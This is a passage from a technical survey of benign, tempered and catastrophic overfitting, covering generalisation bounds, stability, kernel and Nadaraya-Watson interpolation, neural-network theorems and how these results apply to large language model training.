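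The informal calculation suggests that setting α closer to 1 would bring T close to R, at least for very wide models. If α is 1 + 1/ψ, an interpolator can contain a hidden error of only about σ²/ψ, and the excess of T stays within roughly four times that of R. The same change does not help with U. Even with α = 1, the ball at ψ = 100 contains predictors with a gap of about 58, because its radius must still cover the norm needed to fit the noise. The choice of α thus accounts for the difference between T and R in the noisy case, but not for the much larger difference between U and T.

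Later research has mostly extended the calculation of R. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) replaces the limit with approximations that have explicit error bounds at finite sizes.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) covers Mei and Montanari's setting as a special case, but its theorem also requires a positive ridge penalty. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) allows for augmented training data. It bounds how far the test error deviates from its average, but the bound has the penalty to the power 5/2 in a denominator, so it gives no guarantee for exact interpolation, where the penalty is zero.

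The result closest to the unproved assumptions is in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021), which bounds the singular values of random Fourier features for normally distributed data and weights. It finds that the feature matrix can be well conditioned without regularization, but becomes ill-conditioned when there are as many features as examples. This supports the assumption about rank, but for a different activation function and different limits.

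Replacing curved remainders with independent noise is also valid only in a limited range. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that this kind of replacement can fail for random features at quadratic scaling, where the curved part starts to carry information that a model can learn. No published work appears to have calculated U and T at that scaling, or for a network that also trains its first layer.

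## Can a tight bound be computed from the trained model alone?

A good split of the directions for the Gaussian width bound depends on their variances, which are hard to estimate from the training inputs when overfitting is benign. In the signal-plus-junk example with a hundred million junk features, the junk part of XX′ would be almost the same if some junk features had ten times the variance of others, as long as the variances still added up to 100.

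Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, ask whether a bound can do without such knowledge. They consider bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator that depend only on the learned predictor, the sample size n and the confidence level δ. Any formula based on the length of the weight vector and n is an example. They impose two conditions:

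- The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution whose inputs and labels are jointly sub-Gaussian, on the scale of a standard normal distribution.
- It must not worsen abruptly with more data. For the same predictor, increasing n by up to a factor of two may raise the bound by at most a fixed factor.

Every such bound is sometimes very loose. Bartlett and Long construct distributions with Gaussian inputs for which the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2. This holds for most large sample sizes, and the share of exceptions shrinks as δ decreases.

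### One predictor, two distributions

The proof compares two distributions that lead to the same learned predictors. With n = 10,000 training examples, both start from Gaussian inputs with 100 million features. One feature carries the signal, and the rest have tiny variances.

In the repeating distribution, we draw 20,000 inputs once and keep them. Every training or test example picks one of these inputs at random and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to its label. A training set of about 13,900 examples contains about 10,000 different inputs, of which about 6,900 appear exactly once. At each input that appears once, the interpolator predicts the noisy label it was trained on. A new label at the same input has its own noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ², which is σ² above the minimum possible. About 35% of test examples fall on such inputs, so the excess risk is at least 0.35σ². Inputs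 that appear several times raise this to about 0.42σ², because the predictor returns the average of their noisy labels.

In the fresh distribution, every example has a new input, so test inputs never repeat training inputs. Each label's noise is the average of one or more independent draws, and the number of draws has the same distribution as the number of times an input appears in the repeating sample. With 10,000 examples, the excess risk is only about 0.0002σ².

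The minimum-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs in the training set and the average label at each. These have the same distribution in both cases, so the learned predictor does too. A valid bound computed from the predictor alone must be large under the repeating distribution, so it must also be large under the fresh one, where the true excess risk is tiny.

The proof needs the condition on how quickly the bound can worsen because the sample sizes differ, at 13,900 and 10,000. The number of different inputs also varies by about 70 from one repeating sample to the next. The argument therefore shows only that the bound is large for most sample sizes near 10,000.

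Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed samples did not affect one-sided bounds, because they only gave a good predictor a high empirical error. Bartlett and Long's theorem does apply to one-sided bounds, including those proved without uniform convergence.

### What the training error adds

Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem does not contradict their Gaussian width bound, because it only rules out bounds that use neither the training error nor the noise level. They consider the training error crucial. It is about 0.28σ² under the repeating distribution, because no predictor can fit two different labels at the same input, and zero under the fresh distribution. A bound that uses the training error can therefore be large in one case and small in the other.

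The two distributions also have different noise levels, σ² and about 0.83σ². This difference matters because Bartlett and Long consider bounds on the excess risk, whereas Koehler and colleagues bound the risk minus the training error. Even a perfect bound on the risk gives no bound on the excess risk unless we know how much of the risk is unavoidable.

For Gaussian inputs, we can compute a fairly tight bound on the risk from the trained model and its training set. In the running example, the interpolator's norm and the average squared length of the training inputs give a leading term of about 1.16 without a split, compared with a true risk of 1.0015. This calculation doesn't use the individual variances, but it assumes Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't apply to the repeating distribution.

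### Measures that must be tight for every dataset

Bartlett and Long's construction leaves open whether the training set could replace all assumptions about the distribution. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that it cannot if the measure has to be accurate in every case. They study estimators, which are functions that take a trained predictor and its training set and return a guess at the risk. A class of predictors is *estimable* with accuracy ε if a single estimator is very likely to come within ε of the risk for

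- every algorithm that chooses its predictor from the class, and
- every distribution that some predictor in the class labels perfectly.

Suppose the class has a large VC dimension d and the training set has n ≤ d/2 examples. With zero-one loss, no estimator can be guaranteed to estimate the test error to within (d − n)/(4d) with a failure probability clearly below 1/2. When n = d/2, this margin is 1/8. The labels have no noise, so the difficulty is not specific to benign overfitting.

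Seldin's example of birthdays at a university, with n of the 2n students in the sample, shows why. One algorithm happens to return the true assignment of answers to ID numbers whenever it fits the sample, so its risk is zero. Another picks at random among the assignments that fit and is wrong for about half of the students outside the sample, so its risk is about 1/4 or more. Both return an arbitrary-looking assignment that fits the sample perfectly, so an estimator cannot distinguish the two algorithms, and its estimate must be off by about 1/8 or more for one of them.

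Knowing which algorithm produced a model sometimes makes the model's risk easier to estimate. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same predictor, that predictor's training error accurately estimates its risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its risk can be estimated. Suppose no algorithm can learn every distribution in a collection from n examples, but a particular algorithm learns some of them well. If samples from those distributions are hard to distinguish from samples from the others, no estimator can reliably detect when the algorithm has succeeded.

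The example uses parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so with noise-free labels the risk of a learned parity is either 0 or 1/2. Consider a learner that prefers parities of the first n bits whenever one of them fits the n training examples. Choosing which of these bits to include means solving n equations in n unknowns, so such a parity often fits even when the true one involves other bits. The learner then returns a parity of the first n bits whether or not it is the true one. For any deterministic learner with a preference of this kind and at least six training examples, every estimator of the risk has some parity for which it is off by at least 1/4 with probability above 0.32. In a version with 11 labels instead of two, the estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability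 above 0.4, which is little better than flipping a coin.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that their first theorem covers measures based on spectral norms, path norms and sharpness, and that it partly explains why Jiang and colleagues found no measure that worked everywhere, though they acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state either the distributions for which it should be tight or an assumption that restricts what the algorithm can learn.

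The theorem doesn't rule out useful bounds. A bound can be valid for every distribution but tight only for the predictors that training finds on real data. Wilson recommends a bound of this kind, based on weights P(h), which is small only for predictors that received a large weight in advance. It would be loose for the algorithm that happened to favour the true assignment of birthdays, but this would matter little in practice. However, the bound relies on a good choice of weights. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a built-in preference guarantees protection from overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem.

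### Stability

*Algorithmic stability* bounds the generalisation gap using properties of the learning algorithm instead of the class of predictors. An algorithm is uniformly stable at level u if replacing any one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most u. Zhao notes that this worst-case condition makes guarantees easy to derive but can be too strong for large models.

The expected gap between risk and training error is at most u. Suppose we replace training example i with a fresh one and retrain. The new predictor was not trained on example i, so its expected loss on that example is the expected risk. The original predictor's expected loss on example i is the expected training error. The expected gap is therefore the average rise in loss on a training example when we replace it and retrain, and stability limits this rise to u.

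The best known high-probability bound on the gap is of order u + L/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the largest possible loss. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, prove that no general bound can improve on this order. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), computing u is usually intractable for deep networks, so theorists have relied on general properties of the algorithm and the loss.

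An interpolator of noisy labels cannot be stable in this sense. Its gap equals its risk, which is at least σ², so u must be at least σ² for any sample size. In the running example, suppose we replace a training point whose label noise is 1. The old predictor fitted that label exactly, while the new one predicts roughly the true signal, so the loss at that point rises from 0 to about 1. At a typical fresh input, the prediction changes by less than 0.001. The interpolator is accurate because test points are almost always fresh inputs, but u must also bound the change at the replaced point.

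The same limit applies to deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the gap tends to zero if the stability level falls as a power of n. For an interpolator, the risk itself then tends to zero, which is possible only if the labels have no unavoidable error.

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to separate the cases that stability explains from those it does not. The method compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. At step t, the existing difference between the runs grows by at most a factor a_t, and the differing example adds at most b_t. This gives a running limit C on the difference, which Katende calls a certificate:

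C_{t+1} = a_t·C_t + b_t, starting from C₀ = 0.

If the final C is small, so is the expected generalisation gap. Katende also states that C cannot be small for some benignly overfitting interpolators, because replacing one example can change the predictor a lot in directions that rarely matter for fresh inputs. Katende only outlines the proof and does not construct a specific distribution, but the gap is at least σ², so C cannot be small on average.

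Katende's experiments do not test this boundary, because none of them shows benign overfitting. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 features and a noise variance of 0.0625. Gradient descent stopped with a training error of about 0.065, so it did not interpolate. Adam fitted the training data almost exactly, but its test error was 0.22, about 3.5 times the noise variance. Randomly permuting the labels left the test error of gradient descent at 0.060, which suggests there was hardly any signal to learn. Increasing the step size eightfold raised the certificate eightfold and barely changed the test error.

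### Noise that a model stores but does not express

A measure suited to benign overfitting should ignore changes at the training points and track changes at new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) develops such a measure for classification.

Nikolaou first shows that good and bad interpolators memorise the same amount of label noise, so this amount can't be used to tell them apart. Anyone with the trained model and the training inputs can recover every training label, so each interpolator stores all of the label noise. In Nikolaou's main example, the label depends on one feature with eight values, and the input also contains 16 irrelevant bits. Noise flips 15% of the labels on average, which adds 0.595 bits per example, or about 2,440 bits for 4,096 examples. A standard bound on the gap between training and test error is calculated from the information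 that the weights contain about the training set. For interpolators in this example, the bound is at least 45%, however well they predict.

The *expressed information* V at an input x is the entropy of the model's prediction at x when the model is retrained on a new random sample. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction, and 1 bit if two classes are equally likely to be predicted. Nikolaou also measures disagreement, which is how often two models trained on independent samples predict differently. The learners below fit all their training labels, except where a few identical inputs have conflicting labels.

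| Learner | Test error | Excess risk | Disagreement | V (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.150 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.360 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.273 | 0.124 | 0.295 | 0.593 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.280 | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.613 |

The memorise-and-smooth rule returns the stored label for a training input. For any other input, it returns the majority label among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. The nearest-neighbour rule stores just as much noise but copies a single noisy label for each new input.

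For two classes, the excess risk at an input is the difference between the two class probabilities, multiplied by the probability that a retrained model predicts the less likely class. Suppose one class has probability 0.8, so the difference is 0.6. The excess risk is then 0.06 if 10% of retrained models predict the less likely class, and 0.54 if 90% do. V is 0.47 bits in both cases, because it measures only how much the models' predictions vary. In the second case, the most common prediction is the less likely class, which Nikolaou calls *modal bias*. Without modal bias, a low V implies a low excess risk.

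### Choosing a model without held-out labels

This suggests choosing between interpolators by training each candidate on two separate halves of the data and picking the candidate whose two models disagree least on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same mislabelled point tend to agree on its wrong label. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, each mislabelled point is in the training data of four of the five models.

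Nikolaou tested the rule on 15 datasets with three kinds of added label noise and five random seeds, 225 cases in all. The rule chose among six candidates, all designed to interpolate. On average, its choice had a test error 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's. The gap was 1.36 points for selection on a held-out fifth of the noisy labels, 0.98 for two-fold cross-validation and 0.56 for five-fold cross-validation, which took about four times as much computation as the rule.

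The rule uses information that Bartlett and Long's bounds do not use. Under their repeating distribution, unlabelled test inputs would often coincide with training inputs, and the two half-sample models would disagree on those inputs. But unlabelled inputs cannot remove the limits that Gastpar and colleagues prove for parities, because all the distributions in that example share the same known input distribution.

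The criterion ranks learners but does not certify that any of them has low test error. In the table, two random forests disagree on 1.4% of inputs, although each has a test error of 15.4%. Most of that error comes from noise in the labels, which disagreement does not measure.

A model can also have a low V without having learned anything, since one that always gives the same answer has a V of zero. When Nikolaou added more rigid models, bringing the total to 19 candidates, the rule's average loss rose to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Regression has the same problem, because interpolation does not keep its bias small. For minimum-norm regression, V corresponds to the variance part of the excess risk. In the earlier isotropic example, choosing by variance would favour a model with ten times as many features as examples over one with twice as many,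 although the larger model has the higher excess risk.

Nikolaou partly remedies this by estimating modal bias from a comparison of each candidate with the majority vote of all candidates. This reduced the average loss among the six interpolators to 0.33 percentage points. The method works only if most candidates don't share the same mistake, but they may share one if noise affects one class more than the other. If 30% of the labels in class 0 change to class 1 and none change in the other direction, models that fit the noisy labels well will predict class 1 wherever its true probability is above 0.29 instead of 0.5. The models can then agree and still be wrong, and held-out labels with the same noise would not reveal the problem.

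V also describes a training procedure rather than a particular trained model, and the two-half estimate measures that procedure at half the sample size. Nikolaou suggests ways to estimate a similar quantity for a single network, for example by briefly fine-tuning it on resampled labels, but has not tested them. The experiments used small networks and at most a few thousand examples, so it is unknown whether the rule can choose well between large deep networks.

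## How common is harmless overfitting outside well-specified linear regression?

The guarantees for linear regression assume that the expected label is a linear function of the features, and that the data have many more low-variance directions than training examples. Kernel machines and neural networks on real data often meet neither condition. Fitting the noise may then leave some excess risk however large the sample is, which is tolerable if the amount is small. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to the risk as the sample grows:

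| | Regression | Classification with K balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Risk tends to the Bayes risk | Risk tends to the Bayes risk |
| Tempered | Risk settles at a finite value above the Bayes risk | Risk settles between the Bayes risk and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Risk grows without limit | Risk tends to 1 − 1/K, as for random guessing |

Copying the label of the nearest training example leads to tempered overfitting. In regression, the copied label includes noise, so the excess risk tends to the noise variance σ².

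The tempered category is so broad that it can include a predictor that memorises the training labels and gives one constant answer everywhere else. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) therefore uses a stricter definition for classification. Under this definition, overfitting is tempered only if the error on noise-free test labels goes to zero as the label noise does, and catastrophic if some error can remain however little noise there is.

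### Kernel eigenvalues and the cost of noise

Kernel regression is linear regression on infinitely many features, and the kernel's eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the variances of those features. Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the risk that comes from statistical physics. It uses the same implicit penalty τ as the analysis of linear interpolators, the solution of Σ s_j/(s_j + τ) = n. In large samples the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is about

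σ² · n / ( n − Σ (s_j/(s_j + τ))² ).

For a fixed kernel, the result depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay:

| Eigenvalues | Limit of the risk | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(j·(ln j)^α), with α > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| j^(−α), with α > 1 | α·σ² | Tempered |
| j^(−ln j) or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The benign row agrees with the effective-rank theorem, and Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel that belongs there. The Laplace kernel, which sets the similarity of x and z to exp(−‖x − z‖/s), has α = (d + 1)/d for data of intrinsic dimension d, so its excess risk should converge to σ²/d. The same holds on the sphere for the *neural tangent kernel* of ReLU networks, which describes how infinitely wide networks train. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay faster than any power law, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Adding a fixed positive ridge penalty makes all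 these kernels benign.

The formula treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not, so it can give the right regime but the wrong excess risk. In one dimension, the excess risk can be calculated exactly because the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. A prediction between two points mixes their noise with weights t and 1 − t, and the average of t² + (1 − t)² is 2/3. The excess risk is therefore 2σ²/3, while the formula gives σ².

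Asymptotic results can also be a poor guide to what happens at practical sample sizes. On a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, the Gaussian kernel showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting with up to a million examples.

### Why common kernels fail in fixed dimension

Proofs that do not rely on this approximation give similar results for many kernels. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves that interpolating noisy labels with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent in every fixed odd dimension, even if the user picks the kernel's width after seeing the data.

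The argument compares the kernel's width with the typical distance between neighbouring training points, which is about n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in a unit square, this distance is about 0.01.

If the kernel is at least as wide as the typical distance between neighboring training points, about n^(−1/d), the interpolator varies smoothly on that scale. Where it fits a label that is off by σ, it is off by a similar amount throughout a ball of radius about n^(−1/d), whose volume is about 1/n. A fixed fraction of the n training points have such a ball. As n grows, each ball shrinks but the number of balls increases in proportion, so their total contribution to the error stays about constant. If the kernel is much narrower, the interpolator consists of small bumps around the training points and is nearly zero between them, so it misses the signal.

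*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended the result to kernels whose norm is a *Sobolev norm*, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order s. The theorem requires s between d/2 and 3d/4, a range that includes the Laplace kernel whenever the dimension d is above two. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels fail too, but the proof does not cover them. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers a class of translation-invariant kernels, again for any choice of width, but with the training inputs held fixed.

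Stopping just short of interpolation does not prevent harmful overfitting. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that an estimator is inconsistent if its training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. This covers gradient descent that stops too late and ridge regression with too small a penalty. They also proved inconsistency for the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth.

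Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, removed the restriction to kernels. They measure derivatives up to order k in an L^p norm, for any p from 1 up, and require k to lie between d/p and 1.5·d/p. With high probability, every interpolator with at most γ times the minimum norm then has an excess risk of at least

C·γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on n. The bound weakens quickly as the norm grows. For functions of five variables with p = 2 and k = 3, the exponent is −10, so allowing twice the minimum norm lowers the guaranteed excess risk by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem therefore leaves room for interpolators that are much less smooth.

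### Adding spikes on purpose

Bartlett and colleagues observe that anyone can turn a good predictor into an interpolator by adding a narrow correction at each training point. Haas and colleagues build these corrections into the kernel:

k(x, z) = smooth kernel(x, z) + ρ · spike(x, z).

The spike is 1 when x = z and falls to almost zero within a distance much smaller than the gaps between training points. The spikes therefore act like the junk features in linear regression. They add ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so the interpolator predicts new labels like ridge regression with the smooth kernel.

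Haas and colleagues prove that this interpolator is consistent in any fixed dimension if ρ and the spike width are chosen suitably. Under additional smoothness conditions, its excess risk falls at the best rate any method can achieve, up to a factor of (ln n)². Benign overfitting therefore doesn't require high dimension, but in low dimension the predictor has to be very jagged. With 10,000 examples and inputs of unit size, the theorem requires spikes narrower than about 0.000005 in two dimensions and 0.008 in ten. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) shows that minimum-norm kernel interpolation is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the one that defines the risk, so the jaggedness is a drawback even when the risk is low.

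The same idea works for very wide networks if we add a small, rapid oscillation to the activation function. In their main network experiment, Haas and colleagues fitted two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units to 15 noisy points on a circle. Adding a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.014 and about 16 oscillations per unit of input to the ReLU activation brought the test error close to the optimum, while the ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. Removing the sine wave after training left a smooth function close to the true one. Practical training sets are much larger than 15 points, and Haas and colleagues say it is unclear how to design such activation functions for more complex networks.

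Kernel interpolation can fail even in high dimensions. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) prove that the usual kernels are inconsistent in this setting unless the true function is a low-degree polynomial. Barzilai and colleagues also cite several proofs that kernel interpolation is inconsistent whenever the sample size n grows in proportion to d, d², d³ or another whole power of the input dimension d.

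### One parameter, three regimes

The Nadaraya-Watson interpolator, a classical method from the 1960s, can show all three regimes in a fixed dimension. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it predicts the sign of

Σ yᵢ / ‖x − xᵢ‖^β.

The weight of a training point grows without bound as x approaches it, so the method fits every label for any β. Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for β > d and can be catastrophic for β < d. An earlier theorem showed that it is benign for β = d.

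The weights explain why. The i-th nearest of the training points lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is proportional to i^(−β/d). With 10,000 points, idealised distances give these shares of the total weight:

| β | Nearest point | Nearest 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 61% | 99% |
| d | 10% | 53% |
| d/2 | 0.5% | 9% |

For β = 2d, the nearest point has more weight than all the others combined, so a flipped label affects predictions only in its neighbourhood. For β = d, the nearest √n points always have about half of the weight. As the sample grows, these points get closer to x and each point's share of the weight shrinks, so the noise averages out while the prediction still reflects the labels near x. For β = d/2, distant points have most of the weight, so a large class can determine the prediction even inside a small class's region.

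Barzilai and colleagues simulated this last case with 2,000 one-dimensional examples, 10% of them from the negative class. As β fell below 1, the error quickly rose to 10% at every noise level, because the method misclassified the entire negative class. As β increased above 1, the error rose gradually, by an amount that depended on the noise. For points on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best β was 2, the dimension of the surface. The true dimension of real data is usually unknown, so overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

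### Labels that are not linear in the features

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, returns to linear regression with a few signal features and very many junk features, but allows any relation between signal and label. The aim is then to match the best linear predictor. Let ℓ be the length of an input's junk part. The signal weights of the minimum-norm interpolator tend to

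E[x_S x_S′/ℓ²]⁻¹ · E[y·x_S/ℓ²].

If the junk is uncorrelated with the signal and the label, the best linear predictor has the same formula without the division by ℓ². The interpolator minimises a squared error that gives less weight to examples with a long junk part, because fitting their residuals adds less to its norm.

For example, suppose a single signal feature x is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the label is x². The best weight without an intercept is 1.8, which gives a risk of 0.4. If the junk part is twice as long when x = 2, the interpolator's weight tends to 1.5 and its risk to 0.625, and more examples do not bring the risk down to 0.4.

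Both formulas give the true weights if the expected label is linear in x, because reweighting the data can't change the answer in that case. Shamir concludes that benign overfitting will generally not occur when the expected label isn't linear, but this conclusion depends on ℓ varying with the signal or the label. In the signal-plus-junk model, every input has nearly the same junk length, so the weighting cancels out and the interpolator still finds the best linear predictor.

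Shamir also shows that changing the loss can make benign overfitting harmful. An interpolator has zero training error under squared loss, absolute loss and many others, and nothing in the training data indicates which one the user cares about. Suppose that, at some input, the label is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The best prediction is 2 under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss, so no interpolator can be consistent for both. A predictor that answers 2 has an expected absolute error of 3.2, compared with 2.0 for one that answers 0.

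Classification is more forgiving because only the sign of the output matters. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges in direction to the *max-margin* classifier, the smallest weights for which every label times its output is at least 1. Shamir proves that its signal weights tend to the v that minimises

E[ max(0, 1 − y·v·x_S)² / ℓ² ].

Overfitting is benign whenever this v classifies as well as possible. In the simplest case, the only signal feature equals the true class, ±1, and noise flips a fraction η of the labels. If ℓ is constant, the minimum is at v = 1 − 2η. Noise therefore shrinks the weight, but the sign stays correct for every η below one half, so no prediction changes. Shamir proves that if a linear rule could separate the classes without the noise, overfitting is benign for almost any signal distribution when the noise level is low enough, and for symmetric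 mixtures at any noise level below one half.

### When interpolation shrinks the signal too much

Even with noise-free labels, interpolation can be a poor choice in high dimensions. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear model with one signal direction of variance γ and d junk directions of variance 1. Ranade and Sahai simplify the training set by making the junk parts of different examples exactly orthogonal and setting every label to 1. They consider predictors that are linear combinations of the training inputs, the kind that gradient descent from zero produces.

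With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the interpolator needs 500 examples to reach a test error of 0.25, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The best combination of training inputs needs only about 15 examples to reach 0.25, but it then predicts about 26 on every training point instead of 1. Its weights are large enough to get the signal right on new inputs, but on a training point they also pick up that point's own junk part. With the same 15 examples, the interpolator has a test error of 0.94, because matching the training labels requires shrinking the signal weight to 3% of its proper value.

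Ranade and Sahai call this *benign misfitting*: for sample sizes between about d/γ² and d/γ, every good predictor of this kind fits the training data worse than a predictor that always predicts zero. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size finds such a predictor. The interpolator fails in the way the linear theory predicts when the junk variance is too large for the sample. The new finding is that the remedy is to go past interpolation, whereas a ridge penalty would shrink the signal further.

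### Theorems for neural networks

Spencer Frei, Niladri Chatterji and Peter Bartlett proved one of the first theorems on benign overfitting in networks that are not close to linear or kernel methods, in 2022. Each input is +μ or −μ, depending on its class, plus independent noise of roughly unit variance in each of d coordinates. A share η of the labels is wrong. The network has two layers, with fixed output weights and a smoothed leaky ReLU activation, which passes on positive values and shrinks negative ones. For a large enough constant C, the theorem requires:

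- n ≥ C·ln(1/δ) examples.
- d ≥ C·max{ n·|μ|², n²·ln(n/δ) } dimensions.
- A signal with |μ|² ≥ C·ln(n/δ).
- η ≤ 1/C, a small step size and small initial weights.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient descent on the logistic loss then fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and the test error is at most

η + 2·exp( −n·|μ|⁴ / (C·d) ).

The conditions can be understood through the linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a fresh input, the signal contributes about n·|μ|² to the classifier's output and the noise about √(nd). The square of their ratio is n·|μ|⁴/d, the quantity in the exponent. On a training input, the point's own noise contributes about d, which must exceed n·|μ|² for the classifier to fit a wrong label. The dimension must therefore be high enough for memorising, but not so high that the noise outweighs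 the signal on fresh inputs.

If we ignore constants, |μ|² can be at most 10,000 when n = 1,000 and d = 10 million. The bound is almost exactly η at |μ|² = 500, where the exponent is −25, but it is useless at |μ|² = 50, where the exponent is only −0.25.

The condition on n² makes the training inputs nearly orthogonal to one another, and real datasets are far from meeting it. For example, eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes together have 40,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, but the theorem would need at least 17 billion numbers per picture. In 2024, Kedar Karhadkar and co-authors reduced the requirement to a dimension proportional to n, for leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss and a sufficiently strong signal. Even that dimension is at least 13 times the size of these pictures.

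Theorems for attention models are similar. In 2024, Roey Magen and co-authors studied a single softmax attention head, the basic component of the transformers behind current language models. Each input contains signal tokens and noise tokens. They proved that overfitting can be benign after only two steps of gradient descent, and that this requires a sufficiently large ratio of signal length to noise length. A model with one head and artificial tokens is much simpler than a trained language model.

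In low dimension, overfitting is provably harmful in some settings. Karhadkar and colleagues recount a result by Guy Kornowski and co-authors for two-layer networks when the correct label is the same everywhere and noise flips some training labels. Overfitting is only tempered in one dimension, but it is benign if the input dimension d exceeds roughly n²·ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For minimum-norm networks with one input, Nirmit Joshi and co-authors found tempered overfitting under absolute loss and catastrophic overfitting under squared loss. Both can be true of the same network if it makes enormous errors on very short stretches of the input.

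### What trained networks do

Mallinar and colleagues trained networks on data with some labels flipped and measured their error on correctly labelled test data. They trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles. When it interpolated, more training data did not remove the effect of the flipped labels. The test error settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels, so the overfitting was tempered. They found the same with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with pictures of house numbers, and with a different kind of image network.

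In their classification experiments, the curve of test error against label noise approached a straight line with a slope of one. Flipping 10% of the training labels caused errors on roughly 10% of correctly labelled test data, which is about as sensitive to noise as copying the nearest neighbour's label. Interpolation did similar damage on a very simple task, in which a network with three layers of 1,024 units had to learn that every point on a sphere in ten dimensions has the label +1. With 360,000 examples, even slight label noise still caused errors.

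These measurements don't contradict Shamir's favourable results for classification. Those results assume that the dimension grows much faster than the sample size, while the experiments add data to a task of fixed dimension, as happens in practice.

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm from overfitting. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the early-stopped networks approached zero test error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. In a regression task with noise of variance 1, the test error fell close to the Bayes risk early in training, then began to rise once the training error dropped below 1, where the network has to start fitting noise. Networks can therefore learn well from noisy labels, but in these experiments they did so before they interpolated. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size, and they leave open whether interpolating networks overfit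 benignly on any realistic tasks.

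## Which guarantees can be trusted for large models?

Benign overfitting concerns models that fit their training data exactly, but pretraining, which makes up most of a large language model's training, does not usually end with an exact fit. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers typically go through this text once or less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which the training loss is around 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token. This loss corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 14%, whereas a model that fit the data exactly would give it 100%.

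In single-pass training, the loss on each batch before the update is also an unbiased estimate of the current model's risk, as long as the batch does not repeat earlier text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a later stage of training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. This stage need not come close to interpolation either. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so each run used at most 12,800 prompts from datasets of more than 430,000. On database queries, their final model averaged a reward of 0.64 out of a possible 1.

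Interpolation is most likely in supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset. If training repeats a few thousand examples many times, a model with billions of weights can memorise the answers, as image networks memorised random labels. Then the results on interpolators, including those on harmful overfitting, are relevant. In pretraining, the model does not fit the noise, but a bound that covers everything the model could have fitted is still far too large.

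### Counting bits instead of parameters

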